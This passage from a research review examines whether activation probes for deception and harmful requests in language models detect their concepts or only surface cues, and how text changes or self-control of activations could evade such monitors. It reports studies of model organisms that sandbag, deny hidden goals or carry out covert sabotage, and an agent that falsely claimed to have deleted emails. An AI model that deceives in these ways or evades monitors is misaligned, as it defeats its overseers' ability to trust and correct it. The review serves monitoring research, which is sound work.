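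It is unclear whether abstract concepts share directions more than plain ones do. Cho and colleagues found that no single feature from existing sparse autoencoders explained even 6% of the variation in correctness, so correctness, at least, does not have a clean feature of its own. But overlap does the least harm between features that seldom occur together, so we would expect a model's rare features to overlap the most, and rare concepts are not necessarily abstract. A model probably processes Finnish much less often than it has to judge whether someone means well, so by this argument a probe for Finnish might be more fragile than a probe for good intentions.

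## What probes for deception and harm actually respond to

The geometric argument so far depends on a probe labelled "deception" actually measuring deception. Training does not guarantee this, because the probe can use any difference between the deceptive and honest examples to separate them. For instance, if the deceptive examples come from telling a model to deceive, a probe can do very well by detecting the instruction. Such a probe monitors a fairly low-level feature, despite its abstract label. If it is easy to evade, that is weak evidence about whether deception itself is easy to hide.

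### How a cue can take over a probe

Suppose activations have two entries. The first rises by 1 when a reply is deceptive, and the second rises by 3 when the prompt contains an instruction to deceive. In the training data, deception and the instruction always occur together, so deceptive examples average (1, 3) and honest ones (0, 0). If both entries are equally noisy, the best linear probe has w = (1, 3) and a threshold of 5, halfway between the average scores of 0 and 10.

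| Case | Average h | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with the instruction | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Deceptive, no instruction | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Honest, with the instruction | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Honest, no instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.99 on test data with the same pairing. On replies without any instruction, its AUROC drops to 0.59. A probe that read only the first entry would reach 0.76 on those replies, so the activations contain usable information about deception that this probe mostly fails to use. A model that deceives without an instruction scores 1 instead of 10, even though it has done nothing to hide its deception.

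Probes for concrete concepts have this problem too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image-recognition network to detect 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars. For each object, they then trained a second probe to detect pictures that the first had wrongly flagged as containing it. Although none of the pictures used to train the second probe contained the object, it recognised the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets.

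These figures probably overstate the role of cues. The second probe was trained on pictures that the first one scored highly, which would make their directions more similar even if the first probe's mistakes were random. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat high accuracy as proof that a probe, whether for dogs or for lies, has found its concept.

When a probe learns a cue that accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself, the problem may be harder to notice and fix if the concept is abstract. A page with HTML tags is HTML, so the tags are more than an accompanying cue. A probe for Finnish might learn encyclopedic style if all its Finnish examples came from an encyclopedia, but its builder can add Finnish love letters and English encyclopedia articles, with no doubt about how to label them. Someone building a deception probe may not know which cues to remove, and may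 struggle to get deceptive examples without them.

### Harmful requests and their wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked whether probes for harmful requests rely on such cues. They trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. However, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the models, was usually more than 95% accurate.

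Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four datasets, the probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When they reworded the harmless versions to change their typical phrasing, the probes labelled 83–100% of them correctly. Alarming vocabulary also caused false alarms, with the probes flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

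The probes also missed a lot of harm. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B with a set of forbidden questions caught at most 0.5% of the harmful requests in two other collections. Those collections consist largely of commands, as does the harmless training set, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from commands. (These are catch rates at a fixed threshold. The probe may still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, which would make the failure easier to repair.)

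Wang and colleagues also compared layers on three models and found that probes on the first layer were already 94–98% accurate on familiar data. If judging harm takes context and several layers of processing, a probe that succeeds at the first layer is probably detecting something simpler.

The models themselves seem to do better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. The researchers asked about the original requests, which contained telltale words, and not about the ones involving bread, so this is limited evidence that the models can detect harmfulness that the probes fail to read.

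In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words caused an even larger drop, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 for probes of malicious intent. A probe that had only lost its cue would score about 0.5, so the editing probably left or introduced cues pointing the other way. The probes therefore depended on wording, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. In a small pilot, training on contrasting pairs of prompts made the probes more robust.

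A harm probe like this has roughly the weaknesses of a word filter. If a change of wording defeats it, that is evidence about monitors that read low-level features. These were simple probes trained on at most 500 examples per dataset, so deployed monitors with more varied training data may well do better. But tests that compare a "harmfulness" probe with an HTML probe may be comparing two low-level probes, one of which uses a less reliable cue.

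### When the text gives deception away

Probes for deceptive behaviour can use more explicit clues. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The clue may be an instruction to sandbag in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or the model's description of its plan in its written reasoning. When the study filtered out such tokens, as is standard in tests of monitors that read only a model's output, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

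The study also uses model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular bad behaviour. These models never put the behaviour into words. Probes for bias scored 0.58 on them, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text from the other tests. Probes for sandbagging fell from 0.89 on the unfiltered text to 0.51 on the model organisms, which is about chance.

One explanation is that the probe had responded only to the giveaway text, which would be a fault in the probe. Another is that the organism had learned to fail automatically, without forming a plan that a probe could find. In that case, the test would not have contained the concept the probe was meant to detect.

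A similar drop appears when models deceive without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. These scores mostly reflect instructed deception, since only 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one were spontaneous. On a paired version of AUROC, the detectors scored 0.90–1.00 for instructed deception but only 0.53–0.72 for spontaneous deception, which a monitor most needs to catch. Probe performance also depends heavily on how instructions are worded. In a comparison of 2,000 deception probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

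Probes for other abstract concepts seem to have the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions.

### Separating truth from what usually accompanies it

Even without explicit clues, truth tends to correlate with other properties. A chat model usually says true things, so it assigns true statements a higher probability. Its developers also train it to be honest, so a false statement usually breaks a rule. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate these properties.

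In the compliance test, a model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, a scoring rule and several worked examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer is the more likely continuation. In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests.

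The researchers also had models answer factual questions while playing 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, false answers follow a prompt that sets up the character and true answers follow an ordinary prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both true and false answers follow the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for five linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

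| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
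| Similar statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fall below 0.5 when both answers share a prompt. Compliance probably doesn't fully explain this, because the third probe has the worst compliance score in the table, yet sharing a prompt barely hurts its performance. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with a shared prompt, so some other cue must have caused its errors.

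The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, is also linear. Its training data include questions that the system prompt instructs the model to answer falsely, each paired with a true and a false reply. As the researchers acknowledge, this probe unsurprisingly passes tests built around similar conflicts. Its score on the invented characters is more informative because their questions cover quite different topics. This score suggests that these models have a fairly general direction for truth, and that earlier probes missed it partly because of their training data. Builders can therefore correct at least some of the reliance on cues, provided they think of the right cues.

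### When a lie and an honest reply are the same sentence

A stricter test compares lies and honest replies with identical wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which models sometimes deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Among the replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they found 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer."

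They first tried directions that came from role-play. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. On the identical replies, the three main directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 AUROC, while the best 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. Even an arbitrary direction could partly separate the lies from the honest replies because they answered different questions. On the full dataset, the direction built from characters who deny or admit knowledge responded to denials in general, flagging 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

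Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials after both, and compared the average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral, clearly above the range for random directions. It was barely above that range on Qwen and not above it on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

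So at least some models carry a readable trace of whether they know an answer while denying it, although the test can't fully separate knowledge from the topic of the question. The trace was too weak to be a good monitor by itself, even without evasion. With the threshold set so that 1% of honest answers in each dataset raised an alarm, the knowledge direction caught 21% of the lies on Llama, and none of the six detectors compared this way caught half the lies on any model.

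### Labels that depend on belief

All of these tests need labels, and labels for deception are much less certain than labels for plain concepts. A program can check a million web pages for HTML tags. Identifying Finnish takes slightly more care because a text can mix languages, but a Finnish speaker can label nearly every text correctly by reading it. If the output of a probe for Finnish conflicts with such labels, the probe is almost certainly wrong.

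Smith and colleagues argue that labelling an example as deceptive requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. They compare this with explaining an animal's behaviour. Given any two of an animal's beliefs, desires and actions, an observer can often guess the third, and its desires are usually obvious enough. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its actions are just text. If it contradicts itself across two conversations, it can be hard to tell which statement it believes.

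Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and expressionless face, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. In another example, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to someone who claimed to be building a bioweapon, but immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt their plan, which suggests that it didn't intend to mislead them.

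Researchers can settle such cases by defining deception, but their definitions differ. von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because the model's default assistant character rejects them. The same claims might not count as deception under the definition of strategic deception that Smith and colleagues use. Whether a probe is right to fire on them may therefore depend on the definition.

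Wrong labels can also make a probe that detects a cue look better than one that detects deception. Suppose 100 replies are labeled "deceptive", but 30 of them are innocent role-play. A perfect deception detector ranks the 70 real cases above every honest reply but does not distinguish the other 30 from honest replies, so its measured AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If all 100 came with an instruction to deceive and none of the honest replies did, a probe that only detects the instruction scores 1.0, and choosing the probe with the highest score would select the wrong one.

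Some models used in earlier deception experiments may not have been lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They trained 13 new organisms whose written reasoning reveals the relevant belief. One reasons that its user is female and so uses feminine French word endings, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

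Detectors that did not read this reasoning still did badly on the new organisms. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies, was 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.81–0.85 when prompts told the underlying models to lie. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed their deception.

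Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie detectors is circular. To prove an organism is lying, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie, so they can test detectors only on lies that are visible somewhere. Smith and colleagues raise a related worry about labels that come from written reasoning. If every labelled case includes an explicit plan to deceive, a probe that detects such plans will look just like one that detects deception. The leakage results suggest this is a real danger.

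### Whether there is a common mechanism to find

Even with perfect labels, a deception probe might not work. A probe trained on some cases catches others only if they have something in common inside the model. The easiest situation would be a single feature that is active whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues contrast this with an imaginary model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but no pattern in the storage would let a probe pick out new ones.

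Smith and colleagues' more realistic example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Opponents can recognise the habit and prepare for it. Yet the program may have no component for discovered attacks, because its search for good moves may produce each one separately. Smith and colleagues use the example to show that regular behaviour need not have a common internal cause. They do not think language models work exactly this way, and they expect simpler, reflexive kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms.

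Low-level concepts carry much less of this risk. All Finnish texts share words and grammar, so a model very probably uses some of the same internal mechanisms to write them. A bluff and a falsehood the model was trained to repeat have no comparable common features that would require shared mechanisms, so a general deception monitor could be unreliable even when the model isn't trying to evade it.

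### Narrower targets and better training data

One way to avoid the labelling problem is to define deception by its outward results. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a service limit or an order from a supposed authority. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

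Zhang and colleagues distinguished three kinds of misleading report and trained a linear probe for each. Falsification is making a claim that the record contradicts. Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew and should have included in the report. Equivocation is using evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already seen. None of these definitions requires judging intent.

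| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe (37 cases) | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three probes combined (39 cases) | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Of the 39 test cases, 37 were falsification, so the results provide almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation. They do show that detection can fall when several probes share one limit on false alarms. At 5% false positives, the falsification probe caught all 37 of its cases, while the combined detector caught 29 of 39.

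Zhang and colleagues also replayed the Gemini agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of the agents' own. The probes could therefore detect what a reader might infer from the transcript, but not what the deceiving model represented. Falsification is relatively easy to detect this way because the transcript shows whether it happened, so the high AUROC is not evidence that a probe can detect hidden intent.

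In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues instead targeted statements that the model itself believes are false. This leaves out intent and misleading truths, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. For training, they avoided most of that difficulty by using false statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

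Much of the dataset is designed to make simple cues less useful. A true or false answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an accurate answer and false after an inaccurate one, so neither the earlier lie nor the word "Yes" is enough on its own to predict the label. When using the probes, the researchers often supplied both replies and subtracted one score from the other. This cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally, such as alarming vocabulary.

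Four kinds of probe were tested on agents that secretly carried out a harmful side task during ordinary work. The first averaged linear probes from several layers, and the second averaged small neural networks in the same way. The third combined activations across layers and tokens and measured how they varied together, and the fourth was a small transformer that attended to both layers and tokens. The best probes reached 98.7% AUROC on the SHADE-Arena tests and 98.0% on the BashArena tests, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that monitored only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a low false positive rate. At 1% false positives, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the Kimi K3 monitor.

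Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers reached their full training set. However, the agents had instructions to carry out the side task, and the probes may have detected those instructions in the activations, while the text monitors could not see the system prompt. The researchers partly guarded against this by counting steps before the sabotage began as harmless, even though the agent already had its instructions.

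The tests on hidden goals are better evidence that a probe can detect something beyond the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that denied having the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, the transformer probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. In a broader test, they asked each of eight organisms about its own goal and about goals it did not have. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that sandbagged at maths.

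These figures can't be compared directly with the much worse ones from Cooney and colleagues, who made seven of the eight organisms, because balanced accuracy depends on a good choice of threshold and AUROC does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning, which may have removed the most doubtful cases. The maths result also illustrates the labelling problem. When they put an example of the sandbagging into the organism's context, AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. They suggest that without the example, the organism may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie and the probe's low score was correct.

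Another caveat is that a much simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. The method was to ask the organism whether it had been truthful and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the transformer probe. The information therefore already affected what the model was likely to say. A model that had learned to suppress this effect might be much harder to read.

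The LessWrong forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that success with a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model, because the probe may have computed more of the answer itself. This concern matters less for monitoring, where the aim is to catch the behaviour. It also applies less to the SHADE-Arena results, since on most of the larger models all four kinds of probe, including the averaged linear ones, scored within 0.05 of each other.

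At least some probes with abstract labels therefore seem to respond to more than surface cues, particularly when the target is a knowing falsehood and the training data break the obvious correlations. These are the probes worth comparing with probes for HTML or Finnish. A useful requirement for including a probe in that comparison would be that it can separate cases with the same wording but different labels, such as an honest and a dishonest "I do not know the answer." HTML probes can't be tested this way and don't need to be, because identical pages always have the same label.

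## Changes to the input: fine-grained features and whole-text concepts compared

Someone may be able to evade a probe by changing the text, even if the probe does measure the concept on its label. In the most relevant experiment on such changes, replacing a single token disturbed many of a model's narrow features, while probes for the subject of the whole text kept working. This seems to favour monitors for broad concepts, but the researchers chose the replacements to disturb the narrow features, and a narrow feature isn't always a low-level one.

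### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector as a short list of active features. It first computes a score for every feature, much as a linear probe does, and then sets nearly all the scores to zero. TopK SAEs keep only the k highest scores, while JumpReLU SAEs keep each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Each feature has its own direction, and the SAE rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the remaining features. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately from few features.

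The builder of a probe chooses a concept and labels examples of it, but training an SAE produces thousands of features without either step. Researchers then work out what each feature might stand for by reading texts that activate it.

The list of active features in a TopK SAE can change a lot when the activation itself barely changes. Suppose k = 2 and four features score 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.2, so the first two are active. A slight rewording changes the scores to 4.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 0.3. Each score moves by only 0.1, but the third feature replaces the second as one of the two active features. The output of a linear probe that adds up the first three scores would drop only from 11.1 to 11.0.

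### What one replaced token does

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 features on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. The texts were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long and came in contrasting pairs: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about art and science. The researchers ended each text with "The previous sentence is about" and read the activations at that point, where the model is about to name the subject.

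The overlap between two texts is the number of features that are among the k most active for both, divided by k. If k is 50 and the texts share 35 of those features, the overlap is 70%.

In the milder test, another language model wrote 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66–73% of the overlap remained, depending on the model and SAE. The harsher test used an automated search for the replacement token that would disturb the features most, which left an overlap of only about 20–30% on Gemma2-9B.

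Li and colleagues then checked whether the model still represented what the texts were about. They trained linear probes for four whole-text concepts on the model's own activations, not on the SAE's features. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on unaltered texts. The table shows how many percentage points the share of missed cases rose on texts from the harsher test.

| Model | Harmful request | Positive review | Business news | Art or humanities |
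|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | +2.3 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The broad concepts probably held up because, when someone replaces one token of a 15-token request, the other 14 usually still show what the request is about. A narrow feature may depend on just one or two tokens.

Combining many signals also helps. Suppose a harm probe draws on ten features and raises an alarm when at least five are active. If a synonym swap has a 30% chance of switching off each feature, independently of the others, a monitor that relies on one feature misses 30% of the altered texts, while the probe misses about 5%. Someone who can choose which features to switch off will do better than chance, but still has to switch off six instead of one. This is a version of the argument that concepts are harder to hide when the model represents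 them in many places.

The probes may have held up because they read a low-level cue that runs through the whole text, rather than an abstract concept. Wang and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests rely heavily on typical phrasing. Replacing one token leaves most of that phrasing in place, so a probe that relies on it could keep working.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The automated search looked for changes that would disturb the SAE's features, not for ones that would lower a probe's score, so the changes it found may have moved the activations mostly in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The table lists what Li and colleagues tested. They also tracked individual features, including the most active ones for each text, and the third column shows how often those most active features switched off.

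| One-token change | Overlap of top features | Strong features switched off | Whole-text probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, aimed at nothing | 66–73% | None | Not tested |
| Aimed at SAE features | About 20–30% | About 90% | 0 to 4.5 points more misses |
| Aimed at the probe | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

No row of this table compares features and probes fairly. The synonym swaps didn't switch off any of the strong features, so the lost overlap must have come from weaker ones. The swaps wouldn't have defeated a monitor that relied on one of the strong features. The targeted changes did switch off most of the strong features, but there was no equivalent attempt on the probes.

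The objection mostly holds for evasion. The results suggest that whole-text probes tolerate input changes that aren't aimed at them, which should reduce ordinary misses. But the results are weak evidence of how well the probes would work against someone trying to evade them.

A fair experiment would alter texts to change each monitor's own score, with the same limit on how many words can change and the same false positive rate for every monitor. People would check that the altered texts still contained the concept. The monitors would all need the same design, because otherwise weaknesses of SAEs could be mistaken for weaknesses of narrow concepts. Researchers have altered texts to target safety monitors directly, but without a matched set of plain concepts for comparison.

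### Changes aimed at neither

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) comes closer to a fair test because its changes to the prompts targeted neither the features nor a probe. Mei and Ma altered 1,000 everyday prompts in six ways and recorded which features switched off in 27 SAEs across eight models. They also trained probes to detect harmful requests on two of the models and altered 300 test prompts in the same six ways. Each probe was a weighted sum of narrow SAE features.

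| Change to the prompt | Active features that switched off | Harm decisions that changed, Gemma 3 4B | Harm decisions that changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor words replaced by others of the same type | 13% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Stray punctuation | 19% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 45% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 47% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Formatting around the prompt | 48% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
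| Distracting task | 49% | 5.6% | 9.5% |

The probes also remained good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Their AUROC was 0.94 on Gemma and 0.92 on Llama before the changes, and it never fell below 0.90 afterward. The weighted sum was therefore much more stable than its individual features.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because they come from different sets of prompts. Also, a barely active feature can switch off after a tiny change, whereas a probe's decision changes only if its score moves by the whole margin separating it from the decision threshold. The size of a prompt's original margin predicted whether the probe would repeatedly fail on altered versions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on Gemma and 0.90 on Llama. Before any changes, the probes already missed 23% and 33% of harmful prompts.

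A probe that reads many features may still be vulnerable. The Gemma probe used 415 features and the Llama probe 862, yet for a given prompt and type of change, restoring about 20 features to their original values reversed 72% of the probes' errors. Random changes will seldom push those features in the wrong direction together, but a deliberate attack might need to affect only a few dozen.

### How much of the fragility comes from the SAE

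The tool that finds narrow features probably causes some of their fragility. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often an active feature stayed active after the text was paraphrased. Common features, active at least half the time, stayed active in 96–99.8% of cases. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active in only 59–65%.

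The cutoff explains much of this difference. Features just above it dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. In one case, a feature fell from rank 128, the last rank that counted as active, to rank 155, even though the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content. The model may still have represented whatever the feature stood for.

Huang and colleagues made features somewhat more stable by training the SAE to keep active features above their competitors in paraphrases. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 47% to 56%, but the same method didn't help on Gemma-2-9B. They also point out that some rare features may stand for particular words or grammatical forms. Such a feature should switch off when a paraphrase removes that wording, so not every change in the active features is a failure.

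Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that features are less reliable in SAEs that have more of them. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. The average success rate was 92–94% for SAEs with 65,000 features and 85–87% for those with a million. The failures were usually not due to poor imitation, since human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

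One cause is absorption, in which a specific SAE feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a "math" feature may be inactive on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. A monitor that reads only the "math" feature would miss that passage.

Tian and colleagues found slightly better reliability when an SAE activates more features at once, while Huang and colleagues found worse reliability for rare features. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and mostly studied other SAE designs, which may explain the difference.

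### Narrow features can be abstract

Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests that responds to only some of them. The feature is narrow in what it detects even though harmfulness is an abstract concept, so breadth and abstraction can vary separately.

| | Low-level concept | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | A closing HTML tag | A request for help hiding insider trading |
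| Whole-text concept | The text is in Finnish | The text is harmful |

Li and colleagues compared a mixture of narrow features, some probably low-level and others abstract, with four whole-text concepts. Their main result is therefore about breadth and doesn't show that abstract concepts are more robust than low-level ones.

Their probe results allow a rough comparison within the bottom row. Business news and art are fairly plain topics, while harmfulness and sentiment depend more on meaning. Across the three models, misses rose by an average of 0.5 points for the two topics and 1.9 for the two more abstract concepts. This is slight evidence that abstract concepts are easier to disturb, but each figure comes from 600 altered texts, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Some of the altered reviews may also no longer have been positive, because the sentiment of a short review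 can depend on one word.

### Grammar breaks more easily than subject matter

An earlier study suggests that reading a whole sentence isn't enough to make a probe robust. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) trained probes to recover grammatical structure from BERT, RoBERTa, GloVe and Word2Vec. The last two are older methods that give a word the same vector in every sentence. They then replaced a few words with synonyms from a dictionary database that should preserve the grammar.

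Replacing up to two words lowered the probes' accuracy at finding a sentence's root, usually its main verb, by 44 to 61 percentage points, and lowered the share of grammatical links they recovered by 11 to 28 points. The vectors changed much less, with average cosine similarities of about 0.90 to 0.98 between the original and altered versions.

Repetition may explain the contrast with Li and colleagues' probes. A dozen words can indicate that a request is harmful, but usually only a few determine which word is the root of a sentence. If so, a probe's robustness to changes in the input depends on how often the text repeats the evidence for a concept, rather than on how broad or abstract the concept is. Probes for deception could be robust or fragile, because a long cover story may leave many traces in the text, while a one-word lie leaves few.

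These drops probably overstate how fragile grammar is. La Malfa and colleagues tried several alterations of each sentence and kept the worst, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over their synonyms. Some of the replacements also damaged the grammar, as when "Environment Canada" became "surround Canada". The probes were neural networks with around ten million parameters, large enough to learn much about which words tend to go together.

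The results for GloVe and Word2Vec suggest that the probes did learn such patterns. On unaltered sentences, these probes were only slightly worse than those for BERT and RoBERTa, even though a fixed word vector contains no information about the surrounding sentence. The probes must have inferred the structure from the words themselves, so replacing words would naturally make them less accurate. For newer models, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether syntax probes find abstract structure or rely on statistical shortcuts.

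### Simple concepts in misclassified images

Image models show a similar contrast between narrow features and broad categories. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), random noise activated SAE features for weak or absent concepts while the model's top prediction for the image stayed the same. But the noise went directly into the SAE's features, so this test also put the narrow features at a disadvantage.

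An older exploratory experiment examined how plain concepts change when the broad category does change. It used linear probes for colours and shapes at each layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. Small changes to a photo of a lemon made a CLIP-based classifier label it a tomato. In layer 11, the "ovaloid" signal faded and the "sphere" signal grew, but the "sphere" signal hardly changed in layers 0 and 6. When the target was a banana instead, the "yellow" signal stayed about the same in all three layers.

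Monitors for low-level concepts might have an advantage. If a concept is readable from the first layer onwards, a monitor can compare early and late readings and raise an alarm when they disagree. A monitor can't do this for an abstract concept that becomes readable only in late layers.

The experiment is only suggestive, though. It tracked only a few images, and the "sphere" probe may have partly learned to recognise tomatoes. That probe was also less accurate in early layers, so its steady readings there may not tell us much. "Yellow" was readable throughout, but lemons and bananas are both yellow, so the attack could turn one into the other without changing that concept.

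## Whether models control meaningful directions better than meaningless ones

In the experiments on altered text, the activations changed because someone changed the words. A model might also be able to change its own activations. If it could shift them along any direction, every activation monitor would be vulnerable, whatever concept it reads. Models seem to have much less control than that, but in one influential experiment they shifted their activations more easily along a direction with a clear meaning than along directions without one. This would be a problem for monitors, which have to read meaningful directions. It is less clear whether meaning makes a direction easier to control or only makes it easier to guess what text will shift activations along it.

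### Neurofeedback in people

These experiments borrow a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. Researchers turn a person's brain activity into a single number and show it to the person, who tries to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which participants look at pictures of spiders while a computer converts their brain activity into a fear score. They try to lower the score with any mental strategy they like, such as imagining lovely spiders. Real-time neurofeedback with a brain scanner dates back to a 2004 demonstration, according to *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*.

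In a newer version, decoded neurofeedback, participants don't know what the feedback measures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a typical session. The participant sees a face and a circle, and the only instruction is to make the circle as large as possible. A classifier trained beforehand estimates from the brain scan how much the participant likes the face, and this estimate sets the circle's size. Over many trials, participants learn to produce the brain activity that enlarges the circle. Afterwards, they may rate faces they had felt neutral about as more attractive.

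People can learn to control even the firing of a single neuron this way. But Li and colleagues point out that this training takes hours or days, long enough for the connections between neurons to change. People and animals also learn more easily when the score depends on patterns that their neurons already tend to produce together.

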